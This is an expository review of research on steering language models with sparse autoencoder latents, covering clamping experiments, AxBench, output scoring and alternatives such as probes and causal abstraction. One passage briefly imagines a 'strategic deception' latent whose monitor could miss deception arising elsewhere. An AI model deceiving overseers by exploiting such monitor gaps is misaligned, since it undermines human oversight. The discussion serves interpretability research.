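Templeton and colleagues made steering with SAEs famous in 2024. They clamped latents, holding each at a chosen value whatever the text. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

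A less famous latent provides better evidence. It fired on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a Python function, on similar bugs in other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

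The researchers called such results compelling evidence that their labels match the way the model uses the features. They had labelled the latents using only texts that activate them, yet could use the labels to predict the effects of steering in texts where the latents were inactive. A badly wrong label would probably have failed that test. But the researchers chose which latents to show, and a few successes are not enough to estimate how often steering works.

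The arithmetic of clamping also limits what a success can show. The researcher decodes the latents with one value changed, then adds back the original reconstruction error. Every other latent contributes the same amount before and after, so their contributions cancel. If the latent has the direction d and the value z, clamping it to α gives

new activation = x + (α − z)d

In the French cooking example, the activation is (3, 4) and the French cooking latent has a value of 5. Clamping the latent to 10 changes the activation to (3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). This result doesn't depend on how good the rest of the dictionary is, so steering provides evidence about only one direction at a time.

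### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated this work on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. The basic results held. In layer 18, a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and turning up the latent changed this to coffee. More abstract latents, such as one for grief and regret, also worked.

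Other results were sensitive to the layer and strength of steering. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and did little in late ones. The right strength also varied. A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6, and the grammar started to break down at 8. A latent whose label mentioned pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength reported.

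Some latents also fired in contexts their labels did not cover. One labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on the exposure setting of a camera. Another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

When several latents had similar labels, the labels did not reliably show which one to use. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The latent with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four for only two of the five lists.

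These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering fails. Some of the odd results may also be due to chance. The researchers sampled the model's words with some randomness and used the same random seed throughout, so any small disturbance might have turned baseball into soccer. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cast doubt on a method meant for safety. That is reasonable, because using steering for safety requires knowing in advance what it will do.

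The failures are weaker evidence against the claim that latents describe the network. In the "coff" case, the texts that activate the latent are consistent with the effects of suppressing it. Only the label is wrong, and intervention exposed the mistake. The pigeon latent is harder to judge because the label, the latent or the way the researchers steered could be at fault.

### What a latent reads and what it writes

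Labels can mislead because most of them describe only what makes a latent fire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents in two Gemma 2 models on both their inputs and their outputs. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens its direction most directly promotes in the model's output. The input score is the proportion of the latent's top activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the latent raises the model's probability of producing a token from the list after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

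High input scores were typical of latents in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of latents in the last third. Few latents had both. One layer 8 latent fired on the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 latent promoted the word "hair", which was not among the tokens that activated it most. Turning it up by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

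A latent can also correspond closely to a property without affecting the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. To finish a sequence correctly in that language, the network has to keep track of how many more expressions it needs. The researchers found a latent that fired when exactly one more was needed, and clamped it to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. Each time, the network still produced the right number of expressions. A latent for adjectives in a simple version of English had no visible effect either.

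The network must represent the count somehow, since it finishes the sequences correctly. Perhaps later layers read the count from another direction, or from several at once. In either case, the latent is a good sign of what information the network contains but a poor description of how the network uses it.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied latents without using any text. They compared each latent's encoder weights with the vectors that represent input tokens to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output weights to see which tokens it should promote. They also worked out how the direction would affect attention in the next layer, by changing either which tokens a given token attends to or how strongly other tokens attend to it.

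Averaged over layers, about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". That figure depends on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, which they chose so that half the latents in one reference layer would pass each test. The pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cut-offs. Other latents seemed to specialise in directing attention.

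The predictions were then tested by setting latents to zero. Removing a latent from the coherent group nearly always changed the score of its predicted token more than removing a comparison latent from the same layer did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. Removing a latent predicted to direct attention disturbed attention far more than removing a comparison latent did.

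This is better evidence than a label that fits, because the predictions came from the network's own weights. But some of the success was nearly guaranteed. In the last layers, little computation remains between the activation and the output, so removing a direction that promotes a token will almost inevitably lower that token's score. The comparison latents were also real latents from the same SAE, so the experiment shows only that the weights can be used to distinguish kinds of latent. It did not test whether they can be used to distinguish a latent from an arbitrary mixture of latents.

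### AxBench and its critics

If latents were the natural units for controlling a model, we might expect them to control it better than cruder methods do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with 500 concepts. The concepts came from labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and automatically written descriptions of their latents. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it.

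The detection test measures how well a method separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the steering test, a language model gives the steered output separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so output that only repeats the word "bridge" scores zero.

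| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap way of retraining the model) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

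Difference in means is a very simple method that outperformed the SAE on both tests. It averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

The two SAE rows suggest that the latents' labels caused much of the problem in detection. Choosing latents by how well they separated the labelled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. It did not improve the steering score, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the inputs that activate a latent poorly predict its effects.

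Arad and colleagues responded by removing latents with low output scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, close to LoRA's 0.602, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but their baseline is the scores Wu and colleagues reported for these layers, 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' own scores were already higher than that before they removed any latents, so something else in their procedure accounts for part of the gain. Removing latents also removes their concepts from the evaluation, while LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts.

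*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that selecting latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering in three models and with five SAE designs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond most directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but it still trailed prompting.

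The latents had better labels, and the researchers steered only with the best ones. Their SAEs were also sparser, but their checks suggest that sparsity made little difference. The researchers say that AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, whereas they tuned it for each. However, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept in AxBench.

Selection seems to matter at least as much as labelling. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the Neuronpedia labels, their selected latents still steered better than random ones. The new concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, and its score might well have been higher if the researchers had retrained it on the new ones.

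Together, these studies show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but not that a typical latent can control a model. A latent's score, whether high or low, also doesn't settle whether the latent is a feature of the network. A real feature could score badly because its label is wrong, and prompting scores best without identifying any direction.

### Why an effect does not identify a unit

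Suppose that steering with a latent has exactly the effect its label predicts. The direction then matters to the output, but the network need not treat that direction as a unit. For a small step of length ε along a direction d, the change in an output is approximately

ε (g · d)

where g lists how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. If d = 0.6u + 0.8v, the effect is 0.6 times the effect of u plus 0.8 times the effect of v. A sum of two features that the network uses will therefore have an effect too, unless the two happen to cancel, and so will a direction that contains only part of a feature. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained are a practical example, since one kind did as well as the fully trained SAE on an editing test.

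To show that the network uses a direction as a single unit, a researcher also needs to find changes to the activation that don't affect the network's computation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of French and cooking, and suppose that part of the network computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4.5). At (3, 4) the result is 0.5. Moving the activation two units along (0.8, −0.6) gives (4.6, 2.8), which has more French and less cooking, but the result is still 0.5. If the network instead had separate circuits for French and cooking, the same move would strengthen the first and weaken the second. A researcher can't distinguish these networks by turning up the French cooking latent, because that raises French and cooking together.

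Even this test would not rule out a mixture. The network might have a circuit for French cooking and also circuits for its parts, as in Bushnaq's example of elephants and furriness.

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim distinguishes a model's features from an SAE's features. A model's features are, in some sense, the units of its computation, and its weights should show signs of having adapted to them. An SAE's features are directions that help to compress activations from a particular collection of text. The two might coincide, but the SAE's training does not require them to.

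Heimersheim imagines a language model trained without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because such text is common in the SAE's training data, although nothing in the model's training favored a dedicated direction for it. Steering might not reveal the problem, because if the latent combines directions for footnotes, dates and a neutral tone, turning it up could well make the model write something like an encyclopedia.

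In another of his examples, an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk might learn a "strategic deception" latent when the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics. The latent would detect deception in those games, but a monitor built on it could miss deception elsewhere that comes from the same broader feature.

Heimersheim proposes testing whether someone can tell five latents from five made-up directions with similar properties, using the model but not the dataset. This may be possible because a network in superposition has to suppress interference, so it might respond differently to movement along its own features than to movement in arbitrary directions. Liu and Deng's measurements could provide such a test if researchers applied them to random mixtures of latents as well as to the latents.

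He also accepts that someone might use SAEs only as a handy way to describe and manipulate activations. The distinction matters much less for that use, but the user should not say that the latents are the terms in which the model itself works.

### Methods with other assumptions

If SAEs and a different method agree, the value of that agreement depends on which assumptions they share.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Are features directions? | Are few active at once? |
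|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Text, dictionary size, sparsity | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe or difference in means | Labelled texts | Yes | Not assumed |
| Causal abstraction | A proposed algorithm | Directions or flat subspaces, in the usual version | Not assumed |
| Weight decomposition | Text, number of parts, sparsity | Each simple part reads and writes directions | Yes, for the parts |

If a linear probe and a latent have the same direction, that direction is unlikely to be a product of the sparsity penalty or the dictionary size. In the first-letter study, the probes and latents agreed only in part. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents with directions close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and connects this with feature splitting. This supports the idea that directions near the probe's affect the model's behavior,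 but not that any one of these latents is the right unit.

Probes usually outperform SAEs when the concept is known in advance. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise a study by Kantamneni and colleagues of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained directly on the activations, even with little data, unbalanced classes or faulty labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

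In AxBench, probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered even worse than SAEs. This may be because the best direction for detecting a concept can be the wrong one to add. Suppose a concept adds s units of (1, 0) to the activation, while something unrelated adds a varying amount n of (1, 1). The activation is then (s + n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because (s + n) − n = s. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers its second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. If n has the same average with and without the concept, difference in means gives (1, 0), the right direction to add.

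An SAE uses its encoder to detect features in a model's activations and its decoder to reconstruct those activations. A linear probe is trained only for detection, so its direction can differ from a latent's decoder direction without either being wrong.

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. The researcher names a variable in that algorithm, such as "the repeated name", and guesses where the network stores it. The test is to run the network on two inputs, copy the stored part from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. One version, called distributed alignment search, learns where the variable is stored. If b is the activation from the first run, s is the activation from the second, and P is the operation that projects an activation onto the learned subspace, the new activation is

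b − Pb + Ps

The subspace can have several dimensions, so it can represent a circle of weekdays, and the method does not require sparsity. Engels and colleagues followed the same logic when they swapped weekdays, as did Makelov and colleagues when they swapped names. In both cases the SAEs had found something real but were imperfect instruments for controlling it.

Distributed alignment search can also produce artefacts. It searches for a subspace that produces the predicted effect, so a flexible enough search may find one that the network does not normally use. It also tests only the algorithms that someone has thought of. Still, its errors should differ from an SAE's, because an SAE fits the activations regardless of their effects, while distributed alignment search fits only the effects and leaves the rest of the activation unexplained.

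Weight decomposition, which Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey helped to develop, breaks up the network's weights rather than its activations. It looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. It doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions. By definition, the network doesn't need a part on a given input if removing it leaves the output unchanged, which is closer to what Heimersheim wants from a feature of the model.

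But weight decomposition also favors sparsity, as an SAE does, and each of its simplest parts reads one direction and writes another, like a transcoder latent. In the network that draws animals, weight decomposition should in principle do better than an SAE. That network has weights for furriness and tail length but none for giraffes, so a decomposition that reproduced the weights would be unlikely to include a giraffe component.

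A sparse autoencoder's agreement with a probe or with the usual form of causal abstraction cannot test the linear representation hypothesis. Agreement with weight decomposition would be more relevant to whether the network computes with a feature, and less to sparsity.

### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the conflicting results on SAEs come from two different uses. In AxBench and the probing study, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it or produce it. In other work, the researcher starts with a question and uses the SAE to find concepts that answer it. They think SAEs are especially good for the second use, because a researcher has to name a concept before using a probe or a prompt.

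In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. They turned headlines into vectors, trained an SAE on them, picked out the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe those latents. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about some topic get more clicks. To test it, they could mark which headlines fit the description and compare their clicks with those of the other headlines, without using the latent again. The hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

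Whether the latent is an artefact hardly matters for a question like this. If headlines that fit the description do get more clicks, the finding holds regardless of what the network that produced the vectors contains.

Claims about a network have to be tested on the network. In Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active after the model finished a line ending in "grab it" and before it began the next. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers checked by intervening on the latents. Activity alone is not enough evidence. Peng, Movva and colleagues rightly say that it is easy to test whether a proposed feature for addition is active while a model adds, but Menon and colleagues' counting latent was active at the right moments and had no effect.

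Treating latents as hypotheses protects a researcher better against false findings than against missing ones. If a latent's description is wrong, a later test can expose the error. If the SAE has no latent for something, or has absorbed it into other latents, the researcher has no hypothesis to test. For example, someone who uses an SAE to find out what influences a model's hiring decisions can test each influence found among the latents, but can't tell from the latents which influences are missing.
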